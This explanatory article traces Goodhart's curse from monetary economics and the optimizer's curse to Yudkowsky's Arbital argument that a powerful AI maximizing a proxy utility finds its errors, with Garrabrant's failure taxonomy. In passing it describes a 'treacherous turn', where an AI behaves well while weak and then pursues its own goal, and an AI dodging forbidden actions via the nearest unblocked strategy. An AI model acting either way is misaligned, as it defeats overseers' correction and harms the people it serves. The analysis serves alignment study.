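# Goodhart's Curse: The Arbital Argument and Its Tests in Reward-Model Research

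## Goodhart's law, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Goodhart's curse is the claim that strongly optimizing a proxy, U, for a true value, V, selects for places where U exceeds V. V is what people actually want, U is the measure that a person or machine optimizes instead, and the error is X = U − V. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term in *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on the explanatory site Arbital. The idea combines Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis. The optimizer's curse is closely related to the winner's curse, which oil engineers noticed in auctions for drilling rights.

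### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on statistical relationships between money and the wider economy that had held in past data. Those relationships then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes this in a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018). He was not surprised that the relationships weakened somewhat after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the ones the authorities had chosen as targets.

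Charles Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. It has little to do with spurious correlations. Yudkowsky's page gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. When pay doesn't depend on it, the number of lines a programmer writes is some guide to how much work they get done, because nobody has a reason to pad a program. Once lines earn money, programmers pad their code, and the line count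 (U) loses much of whatever link it had to productivity (V).

### The winner's curse

A measure can also mislead when nobody games it. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid their industry so badly. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their reasoning. Several firms bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each firm's experts estimate its value. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but they vary widely because nobody can see the oil. The firm with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most and win, then find that the tract is worth less than they estimated. The engineers' insight, as a book excerpt in Fortune (2025) puts it in statistical terms, was that the auctions a firm won were not a random sample of its bids.

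Thaler describes two versions of the winner's curse. In the stronger version, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the experts estimated, but the winner may still make a smaller profit than expected.

A rational bidder can avoid both by estimating what the tract is probably worth *if this bid wins*, which would mean that every rival valued it less, and bidding on that lower figure. The correction has to grow with the number of rivals. Capen and his colleagues observed that a firm that may feel fine about beating two or three others should feel ill about beating fifty. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) identify uncertainty about the item's value as the other factor that makes the winner more likely to have overestimated it.

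Many real bidders do not make the correction. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to MBA students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' average guess was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments that Thaler reviews, by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders made money, but groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction when rational play would have earned them $4.68. The larger groups lost money because they bid more aggressively against more rivals, when they should have bid less.

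The results from the oil leases are harder to interpret. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and only 22% of the leases made a profit. A second team, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, concluded that the firms would have made money overall. But 12 of the 18 main bidders in that study would have done better by scaling down all their bids, and the median firm should have bid about two thirds of what it did. These results support the milder version of the curse better than the harsher one.

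### The optimizer's curse

The same effect can occur without an auction, when one decision-maker chooses among options using imperfect estimates, as the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The decision-maker's own estimates take the place of competing bids. Suppose a company is choosing among n projects. Project i has a true value V_i, which an analyst with unlimited time and money could work out, and an estimate U_i = V_i + X_i from the limited study that the company can afford. The estimates are unbiased, so each error X_i averages zero. But when the company picks the project with the highest estimate, that project's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate.

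In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, a company chooses among three options, each with a true value of 0. The three estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three tends to be too high. It falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, and its mean is 0.85. The company therefore overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 standard deviations on average, which Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures of 1.03 for four options and 1.54 for ten. The growth slows as options are added, and the figure is only about 2 for thirty.

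The general proof takes one line. Call the chosen option k and the truly best option b. Then

U_k − V_k ≥ U_k − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because k has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, so it averages zero. The left-hand side, the error in the estimate of the *chosen* option, must therefore average zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if b is certain to have the highest estimate. The argument doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

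The size of the curse depends on whether the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler take two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision-maker will choose an overestimated option. If both estimates always have the same error, it doesn't affect the comparison, so the chosen estimate is as likely to be too low as too high and the curse disappears.

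Three options of identical value are the worst case. When the options really differ, the best one has a head start and luck decides less. Smith and Winkler gave the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and simulated the choice for a range of separations Δ. They got the disappointment figures wrong. After Tim Nieman, of the firm Geomatrix Consultants, drew their attention to the mistake, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new ones:

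| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, as first printed | Expected disappointment, corrected | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, or one standard deviation of the estimates, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. As separation grows, the curse shrinks much more slowly than the original article suggested. Ben-Haim's notes still gave the old numbers twelve years after the correction.

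Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation without explaining it, but *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) suggests what it may have been. The paper studies companies that test several versions of a product and launch the winner, and it separates three quantities. Disappointment is the estimate of the chosen option minus that option's true value. Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option. The third is the estimate of the chosen option minus the true value of the best one, so disappointment equals the third quantity plus regret. At a separation of 1.0, the decision-maker chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses 1 or 2 units each time, so regret averages about 0.3. That is roughly the difference between 0.22 and 0.54, and the other rows fit the same pattern. The first-printed column looks very much like the third quantity, which compares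 the estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one.

With three options all worth 0, disappointment is at its largest, but regret is zero because every choice is equally good. Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse*, where he writes that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions. Yudkowsky's worry about AI, however, is that V itself will be low. Smith and Winkler's theorem does not establish this by itself, because it shows only that V will be lower than U.

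### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's cure is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. They call this "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates. When the prior and the errors are both normal, the revised estimate is

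revised estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (U − m),

where m is the prior mean, τ² the prior variance (how much true values differ from one option to another) and σ² the error variance (how noisy the estimate is). The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate toward m. A precise estimate hardly moves and a noisy one moves a long way. The rule is a standard one in statistics, and Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, writes it in an equivalent form, as an average of the prior mean and the estimate that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. In the example with three worthless options the true values do not vary at all, so τ² is 0, and all three forecasts correctly shrink to 0.

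The original estimates are unbiased for a fixed true value, so if a project is worth 10, studies of it will average 10. They still need correcting because the decision-maker knows the estimate and wants to know the value. The revised figure is the average true value of an option *given* the estimates. That holds for whichever option the decision-maker picks, including the highest, so the average disappointment is zero.

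The correction can change the decision when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and two options have estimates of 2 and 3. If both error variances are 1, the correction halves the estimates to 1 and 1.5, and the second option still leads. The ranking stays the same for any list of options with a common prior and equal error variances, because every estimate moves toward the same point by the same proportion. But if the second estimate has an error variance of 4, the correction reduces it to a fifth of its value, 0.6, and the first option wins.

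A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which the curse leads to a worse choice as well as an overestimate. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a number written on it. The first box is marked 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine is marked with its true count plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of these nine numbers is 60. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, when they could have had a certain 50.

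The formula does not include the number of options. Disappointment grows with the length of the list, yet the Bayesian makes the same adjustment to a project whether it came first out of three or first out of three thousand. Senn's article discusses this puzzle, which goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid, and points out how heavily the answer depends on the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, shows what happens when the prior is wrong. The guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the decision-maker's prior matches the way the true values arise. People who are unsure tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which shrinks the estimates too little. If the right multiplier is one half and an overly wide prior makes it three quarters, an estimate of 2 becomes a forecast of 1.5 instead of 1, and some of the curse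 remains. Yudkowsky raises the same objection for the case of a very powerful searcher.

One way to avoid needing a prior is to collect two independent estimates of each option, using the first to choose an option and the second to forecast its value. Luck in the first estimate then cannot inflate the forecast, which is why people who build machine-learning models test the chosen model on data not used to choose it. The drawback is that the choice uses less information. Berman and colleagues compared methods of this kind with several others in simulations and found that none was best overall, though simply choosing the option with the highest estimate kept regret lowest.

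### Terms from reward-model training

Most experiments on Goodhart's curse use language models, so describing them requires a few terms from language-model training. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons to score another model's outputs. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answers tend to get higher scores. The reward model's score is the proxy U, and what people actually want from the answer is V.

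*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses that score to train the language model. Over many rounds, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

*Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. This is very nearly Smith and Winkler's set-up, with n options, an imperfect estimate of each and a rule of taking the one with the highest estimate. The important difference is that a reward model's errors may be biased or not normally distributed.

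*KL divergence* measures how far either method has moved the distribution of outputs away from the starting model's. It is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability after optimization divided by its probability before. It is 0 if the distribution hasn't changed. If the starting model gave answers from a certain set one time in a thousand, and the optimized system gives only those answers with the same relative odds, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Developers who use RLHF commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalize the model for moving away from its starting distribution.

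## What the Arbital page argues

Arbital's founders envisioned it as a successor to Wikipedia. Yudkowsky proposed the site around the summer of 2014, as one of its founders recalls in *Arbital postmortem*. Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want. The project ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement from the team that later moved its contents to the discussion forum LessWrong.

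His page *Goodhart's Curse* is undated, but the reference list of *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to Yudkowsky and dates it to 2017. Scott Garrabrant's blog post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* repeats the page's definition almost word for word, and a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to that post on 3 October 2017, so Yudkowsky wrote the definition before then, most likely earlier that year. This is consistent with *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a selection by the LessWrong team, which dates the whole collection to about 2015–2017.

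### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's claim is about a powerful agent that optimizes U "neutrally", meaning that it seeks high U and has no aim regarding V.

1. People have true values, V, and try to convey them to a powerful AI. The AI ends up with a utility function, U, which gives a score to every outcome it could bring about. The method is imperfect, so U and V differ in places.
2. The method may still be fair. U can be "locally" unbiased, so that the score of any one outcome, picked in advance, is neither too high nor too low on average.
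3. The AI looks for the outcome with the highest score. Because U = V + X, an outcome can score highly by being good (high V) or by having a large upward error (high X). Taking the highest score selects for both.
4. The largest upward errors tend to lie where the AI learned V badly, because scores are least reliable there. The search is likely to end in one of those regions.
5. This can happen even if the AI never compares outcomes one by one. Gradient ascent, which improves a plan through repeated small changes in whichever direction raises U fastest, also climbs toward upward errors.
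6. A more powerful AI searches a larger space. It can find smaller loopholes and magnify more minor flaws, so the curse grows worse as the AI becomes more capable.

Yudkowsky concludes that powerful optimization is "strongly liable to blow up anything we'd regard as an error" in the definition of U.

Most of this is the optimizer's curse, with outcomes in place of a company's projects. Yudkowsky's example of bank regulation shows more clearly what Goodhart's law adds. Suppose a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, under some exact legal definition. Accountants then rearrange balance sheets to reach the highest figure the definition allows, and the figure becomes a much worse guide to whether a bank is stable. The accountants deliberately look for gaps between the measure and its purpose, which Smith and Winkler's company never does. Yudkowsky argues that a thorough enough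 search for high U will find such gaps even if no one is looking for them.

### How much of the argument has a proof

The third step, that taking the highest score selects for error, follows from Smith and Winkler's theorem. The theorem requires the second step, that the value-learning method is unbiased. Nobody knows whether a real method would be, but Yudkowsky grants the assumption to show that the problem remains even when the method is unbiased.

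The claim about badly learned regions holds in simple cases, but it depends on the number of options. Suppose two actions have equal value, and the estimates of one have a standard deviation of 2 while the estimates of the other have a standard deviation of 100. Each action is equally likely to have the higher estimate. With five actions of each kind, however, one of the noisy five has the highest estimate about 97% of the time, because a large upward error in any one of them is enough.

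Yudkowsky asserts the claim about gradient ascent without deriving it, but a short calculation supports part of it. Imagine a plan with a single adjustable setting. At the starting point, let v be the slope of V, which says how fast the true value rises as the setting increases, and let x be the slope of the error. The slope of U is v + x, so gradient ascent moves the setting by a small amount proportional to v + x. The error then changes in proportion to

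x(v + x) = x² + xv.

If U is unbiased, x averages zero, and so does xv. But x² can't be negative, so the error rises on average. Where V has levelled off, v is zero and the error alone determines which way the agent moves.

By the same calculation, V changes in proportion to v(v + x), so its average rise is proportional to v². At the start of the climb, the plan therefore tends to get both better and more overestimated. The calculation doesn't apply to later steps, because by then the agent's position depends on the errors it has already followed.

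In *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, Sören Mind (2017), a reader of the page, suggested adversarial examples as a real case in which this kind of climb goes badly. These are inputs that someone has adjusted, usually by following a gradient, until a neural network gives a badly wrong answer. An AI that uses a neural network to estimate how good a situation is could adjust the situation in the same way until the estimate is very high. Mind adds that the input must have many dimensions, so that there are many directions in which to adjust it. The parallel makes the fifth step more plausible for neural networks than a one-dimensional calculation can.

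The last step, that a wider search makes the curse worse, is the least secure. Adding options can only raise the highest available U, but some of the new options may be truly better, which would raise V too. Yudkowsky lists circumstances in which an agent can reason well about a very large set of options. The agent might have a good prior and know how noisy its estimates are. Its estimates might be very precise, or nearly all of their error might be shared between options, so that it doesn't affect the ranking. Or the best options might be better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. He argues that a powerful AI could not safely rely on the first of these. He doesn't argue that the last two would fail, and he writes that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

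His conclusion is also slightly broader than his argument, which applies only to outcomes that U overestimates. If U scores a good outcome too low, the AI will tend to pass over it. People lose its benefits, but optimization does not magnify the mistake.

### The genie

In the familiar story, a genie grants a wish exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it. One explanation is that the genie is evil. It knows what the wisher truly wants, V, and looks for the outcome that satisfies the wording, U, while making V as low as possible.

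Yudkowsky describes a genie that isn't spiteful. It looks only for very large values of U, which is where U is unusually likely to exceed V. The genie therefore behaves as if it were looking for loopholes in the wish. Someone who watches it find one loophole after another might reasonably suspect spite, but the genie doesn't consider V when it searches.

Developers cannot remove this danger just by making sure that the AI does not want to harm anyone. A neutral optimizer does not try to lower V, but it can still bring about a very bad outcome if a mistake in U gives that outcome the highest score.

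The neutral genie is also less dangerous in one respect than the evil one, which always makes V as low as the wording permits. With a neutral genie, V depends on which outcomes U happens to overestimate, and those might be harmless.

### The ten-action example

Yudkowsky gives one numerical example, in which an agent must choose among ten actions using an unbiased estimate of each action's value. Five of the actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. He observes that the agent is likely to pick one of the bad actions, and the probability is easy to calculate if the errors are independent.

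The highest of the five good estimates averages about $12. The highest of the five bad ones averages about $96, because the highest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A good action wins only if all five bad estimates fall below about $12. Each has a 63% chance of doing so, and all five do about 10% of the time, so the agent picks a bad action about 90% of the time.

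The action the agent chooses by optimizing has an average true value of about −$17. It would do better by ignoring its estimates and picking an action at random, which would average −$5.

The result depends on the assumption that the agent's estimates are less accurate for the bad actions than for the good ones. If the errors were reversed, with a standard deviation of $100 for the good actions and $2 for the bad ones, the highest estimate would average about $126 and would belong to a good action 99% of the time. The agent would still overestimate its choice by well over $100, as in the original example. But it would almost always end up with $10, whereas an evil genie would choose a bad action in both versions.

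So a large gap between U and V implies that V is low only if the outcomes that the AI understands badly also tend to be bad. Yudkowsky's example assumes this, and anyone worried about the curse has to show it as a substantial part of their case.

### Wider searches and the rocket comparison

The example also shows how a search can become more dangerous as it covers more actions, even if the values and errors stay as Yudkowsky has them.

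| Good actions | Bad actions | Chance that the agent picks a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 99% |

With one action of each kind, the agent's estimates lead it to choose well 62% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random. With ten of each kind, using the estimates is worse than choosing at random. The agent's estimate of any single action is equally accurate in every row. A test on pairs of actions would show the agent choosing somewhat better than chance, but would give no warning of how it would choose among twenty.

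Yudkowsky warns of a possible "context disaster", his term for a system that behaves well in one setting and badly in another. The LessWrong team, in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, explains it as the question of whether an AI that is safe in training, when it is less capable, will stay safe in use, when it is much smarter. More recent writers would call the failure misgeneralization.

He also uses the curse to support comparing AI alignment to building a rocket. Both are hard, he writes, because "enormous pressures will break things that don't break in less extreme engineering domains". A weak valve that lasts for years in a household boiler may fail at once in a rocket engine. Similarly, a small mistake in U may be harmless when a system considers a few ordinary options, but determine the outcome when it searches billions of strange ones.

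The table fits the rocket comparison only because each new batch of actions contains the same share of noisy, bad ones. If the agent's extra options were all good and precisely estimated, a wider search would do no damage. If the agent had a thousand good actions and the original five bad ones, instead of ten good and ten bad, it would pick a bad action slightly less often than before. The rocket comparison gives engineers a reason to be careful about small errors, but it doesn't show how common the dangerous errors are.

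On another Arbital page, about what he calls the "nearest unblocked strategy", Yudkowsky argues that correcting mistakes as they appear tends to fail with a capable AI. If its makers forbid one course of action, the AI takes the next best one that they didn't think to forbid. Something similar happens in the ten-action example. If the agent picks a bad action and someone removes it from the list, the action with the highest remaining estimate is also bad about two thirds of the time. Patching eventually works in this example because there are only five bad actions, but the worry is about searches too large for it to work.

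### When the Bayesian remedy contains a mistake

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which shrinks noisy estimates toward a prior mean, makes a good action win almost every time in the ten-action example. Suppose the agent's prior has a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $20, which roughly matches the ten true values' mean of −$5 and standard deviation of $15. The agent multiplies each bad action's estimate by 400 / (400 + 10,000), or about 0.04, so a typical top estimate of $96 shrinks to about $4. The good actions' estimates are precise and hardly change, so the best stays near $12. To beat it, a bad action would typically need an original estimate above about $317. The exact threshold depends on the best good action's estimate, and once that variation is included, a bad action wins roughly once in 300 attempts.

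Yudkowsky objects that this assumes the prior and the variance estimates are perfect. If they contain large flaws, he argues, a search over a very wide space of possibilities will tend to find them. For example, suppose the agent choosing among the same ten actions is wrong about how noisy the bad estimates are.

| Assumed standard deviation of the bad estimates (true figure $100) | Typical top bad estimate after shrinking | Chance that the agent picks a bad action |
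|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4 | 0.3% |
| $50 | $13 | 53% |
| $10 | $77 | 89% |

An agent that thinks the error is $10 shrinks the top bad estimate only to about $77, and does almost as badly as with no correction. Even an agent that is wrong about the error by a factor of two picks a bad action slightly more than half the time. A mistaken prior can do the same damage. If the agent knows the errors exactly but gives its prior a standard deviation of $200 instead of $20, it again shrinks the top estimate only to $77.

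Being wrong about a few of the bad actions is enough to mislead the agent. Suppose it has the right prior and the right error for nine of the ten actions, but thinks the error for one bad action is $10. It will choose that action about 36% of the time. Now suppose the list has 1,000 actions, half good and half bad, and the agent makes the same mistake about just ten of the bad ones. It has the right error for 99% of the actions, but it picks a bad one about 98% of the time. Its corrections would look excellent averaged over the whole list, but the agent chooses the action with the highest corrected estimate, which is very often one of those ten.

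To choose well, the agent has to identify which of its estimates are poor. Being equally cautious about all of them would not fix the problem. If the agent assumed an error of $100 for all ten actions in the original example, it would shrink every estimate by the same proportion and leave their ranking unchanged. Its estimate of the chosen action's value would be lower, which is an improvement, but it would still pick a bad action 90% of the time.

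That requirement is hard to meet for an AI that has learned human values imperfectly, because it may have little idea that anything is wrong where it learned them worst. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty for an AI that is uncertain about its own goal, and for mild optimization, in which the AI pursues its goal without searching for the most extreme solution. Both depend on definitions that people have to write, and any mistake in those definitions is another flaw the search can find.

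## Garrabrant's counterexample and the kinds of proxy failure

Yudkowsky admits that he does not know exactly when the curse applies, and he gives an example in which it does almost no harm. He credits the example to Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization Yudkowsky co-founded. Garrabrant later classified the ways a proxy can fail, first into three levels and then into four types.

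### A noisy proxy that still works

*Goodhart's Curse* describes a case in which two positively correlated quantities, U and V, have a joint normal distribution, so a scatter plot of them looks like an oval cloud, densest in the middle. Someone who wants as much V as possible but can see only U does best by choosing the option with the highest U. V will fall short of U, but it will probably still be very high.

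To put numbers on this, let V and the error X be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let U = V + X. V and X vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score:

average V given U = U / 2.

This keeps rising however high U goes, so an agent that can see only U can't do better than picking the option with the highest U. On average, it gets the following results.

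| Number of options | U of the chosen option | V of the chosen option | Highest V on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

With a million options, the agent overestimates the value of its choice by 3.4, but that choice is still better than about 99.97% of the list. An agent that could see V directly would do as well with only about 2,000 options. The chance that the agent's choice is worse than the average option is roughly one in a million.

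A weaker correlation shrinks the gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. If the correlation between U and V were 0.1, the option with the highest U out of a million would have a V about 0.5 standard deviations above average.

Yudkowsky argues that a wider search magnifies errors in U. It does in this example, where the overestimate grows from 1.1 to 4.3 down the table, but V grows just as much. A more powerful optimizer here overestimates what it will get by more, and it also gets more of what people want.

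### Disappointment and bad choices

Several readers used this to object to Yudkowsky's whole argument. They were commenting on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a post in which Gordon Worley argues that the curse will defeat most proposals for aligning AI once optimization is strong enough. One commenter replied, much as Gelman does, that the optimizer's curse causes disappointment but doesn't make the choice worse. Another asked why anyone should care if the AI delivers "a mere Utopia" after expecting something even better.

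The second commenter illustrated the point with an imaginary machine that can predict which of two plans is better, but not how good either one is. Because it forms no expectation of a plan's value, the result cannot fall short of one, and the optimizer's curse does not apply. Yet the machine would make the same investments and give the same advice as an ordinary AI that ranked plans in the same way. The commenter would have no strong preference between the two, and would worry equally about having given either one the wrong U.

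Worley answered that something like the curse probably survives when an agent has only a ranking, though he knew of no proof. Yudkowsky's ten-action example supports him. A comparing machine that ranked those actions by the same noisy estimates would put a bad one first just as often, even though it would have no predicted value for the outcome to fall short of.

So the objection is correct when every estimate is equally noisy, but it can fail when some are much noisier than others. The noise in learned estimates is usually uneven. For example, many different curves can fit the same data, and they nearly agree close to the data points but diverge farther away. Likewise, an AI that learned V from examples would be least accurate about the outcomes least like its examples, and a wide search includes many of those.

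Worley also argued that errors compound over repeated choices and could leave people worse off than if they had never started. That doesn't follow from the optimizer's curse alone. In the normal example, each choice beats a random pick on average, so a thousand separate choices add up to a large gain. For the errors to compound into a loss, early mistakes would have to make the later options worse.

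### The smile maximizer

Yudkowsky answers the normal case with an example in which the proxy fails completely. People train an AI to produce smiles, as a proxy for happiness. The AI can get the most smiles by making molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness.

He then considers the reverse case, in which an AI maximizes true happiness among biological humans. There would be more smiles than there would otherwise be, because happy people smile, though by his rough figure they might be only about 10⁻³⁰ of all the smiles that could exist. Maximizing V therefore raises U, even though maximizing U leaves V at zero.

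There is no such asymmetry when U and V are jointly normal. Picking the option with the highest V out of a million gives a U that is 3.4 standard deviations above its average, and picking the one with the highest U does the same for V. Smiles and happiness therefore cannot be jointly normal across everything an AI could bring about, even if they are close to it among ordinary people.

Yudkowsky calls the asymmetry a hint about the missing condition but offers only a rough picture. In that picture, U has many separate peaks, and V is highest at one of them. But another peak of U is far taller, and V is low there.

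The asymmetry also helps explain why people might pick such a bad proxy. They notice that happy people smile, so they learn what U is like when V is high. But they need to know what V is like when U is enormous, and they can't learn that by watching happy people.

### Garrabrant's three levels

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which MIRI (2017) listed as new in its newsletter of 24 September, Garrabrant starts from Yudkowsky's definition and describes three mechanisms by which the curse operates. Level 1 is regression to the mean, as in the normal case, where he agrees that taking the largest U is often still the best anyone can do.

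At level 2, U and V are correlated overall, but the correlation disappears where U is very high. In Garrabrant's simplest example, U is a random whole number from 0 to 1000 and V is the remainder when U is divided by 1000. The two are equal everywhere except at U = 1000, where V is 0. Their correlation is still 0.994, because they differ at only one of the 1,001 points.

Suppose an agent draws numbers at random and keeps the one with the highest U. The average V is 499 for a single draw and about 939 for the best of 30. But with more draws the agent is more likely to draw 1000, so the average V falls to about 370 for the best of 1,000 draws and about 7 for the best of 5,000. These differences come only from the number of draws, since U and V stay the same.

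This is a small version of the smile maximizer. V reaches its maximum, 999, at the second-highest value of U and its minimum at the highest value of U.

Garrabrant's more realistic level 2 example returns to the normal distribution, with U and V still correlated, but allows only points inside a large circle around the center. The point with the highest U is on the edge of the circle, where V is zero. As the agent samples more points, both U and V improve at first. Once it has sampled enough to find points near the edge, the boundary matters more than the correlation.

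The decline can appear only after a very long search. If the correlation is 0.8 and the radius of the circle is five standard deviations, V peaks at about 2.7 when the agent samples several thousand points. It falls to about 2 at a hundred million points and below 1 only at tens of trillions. Someone who tested the proxy on a few thousand options would see V improving throughout.

Level 3 involves another agent whose goal, W, conflicts with V. In Garrabrant's version of the lines-of-code example, a programmer who would rather slack off writes a script that generates useless lines. Garrabrant thinks this mechanism contributes most to Goodhart's original law. He also uses it to explain the "treacherous turn", in which an AI does what people want while it is too weak to take over, then pursues its own goal once it is strong enough.

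### The four types

Garrabrant now regards the three levels as out of date. In his December 2017 post "Goodhart Taxonomy", he renamed them and added a type that concerns cause and effect. He and David Manheim then turned the post into a paper. His announcement of the paper, MIRI's *New paper*, illustrates each type with an example from basketball.

| Type | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
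| Regressional | Selecting for high U also selects for the error X | Height helps, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse |
| Extremal | Situations with extreme U differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed the link with V | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises U in a way that does nothing for V | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball, because players are tall |
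| Adversarial | Another agent makes high U coincide with its own goal | Players who hope to join the NBA lie about their height |

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides several of the types further. Extremal failure can come from an inadequate model. People may fit a simple formula that leaves out some terms because those terms are too small to notice in ordinary cases, and selection then moves to cases where they are large. Extremal failure can also come from a change of regime, where the formula is right for ordinary cases but a different relationship holds beyond some threshold. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than those it was designed for.

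Causal failure can happen even when no one is uncertain or mistaken about how U and V are related. A planner might use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but building enough windmills there changes the wind, and the model no longer fits. In a cruder case, a teacher raises students' grades by altering them, without improving the students' learning.

Manheim and Garrabrant also show how an adversary can exploit a proxy without tampering with it. Suppose, as before, that a regulator will choose the option with the highest U = V + X. Another agent acts first and wants a high W, which is unrelated to both V and X. It favors options in which W × X is high. These can include options where W and X are both very negative, but the regulator's choice will have a large positive X, and among options with positive X, a high W × X means a high W.

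In a simple version, W has a standard normal distribution and the agent removes every option in which W and X have opposite signs. The average W of the remaining options is still zero. If the regulator then chooses the option with the highest U from a million of them, X will be around 3.4, so W will almost certainly be positive, with an average of 0.8. V is no lower than before because W is unrelated to V in this version. If W and V competed for the same resources, as in Garrabrant's level 3, the increase in W would lower V.

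### Which types the Arbital argument covers

Yudkowsky's argument covers regressional and extremal failure. Its central step, that taking the highest score selects for upward error, is regressional. His claims about badly learned regions and wider searches are mostly extremal, since they concern what happens when an AI moves beyond the cases where people checked U against V.

The ten-action example fits neither the regressional nor the extremal type well. It looks regressional because all its errors are unbiased noise. But Manheim and Garrabrant expect V to be higher than usual among options with very high U when noise is the only problem, and here it is lower. Their simple model gives every option the same amount of noise, but unequal noise can do as much damage as an extremal failure without changing how U relates to V on average.

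Yudkowsky's argument excludes adversarial failure by definition because its optimizer is neutral, although the accountants in his bank example are adversaries. Garrabrant stretched the term "Goodhart's curse" when he listed an opposing agent among its mechanisms.

None of the steps in Yudkowsky's argument depends on cause and effect, but the smile maximizer is a causal failure as well as an extremal one. Happiness causes smiles, and the AI makes smiles without making anyone happy. The causal failure would occur even if the AI made only a few molecular smiley faces. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the types often occur together.

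Adversarial examples, which Mind suggested as a real case of the curse, belong with extremal failure despite their name, because an AI can produce them without any opponent. Mind also explains that the normal case is so harmless because each option is just a pair of numbers, so the AI has nothing to adjust.

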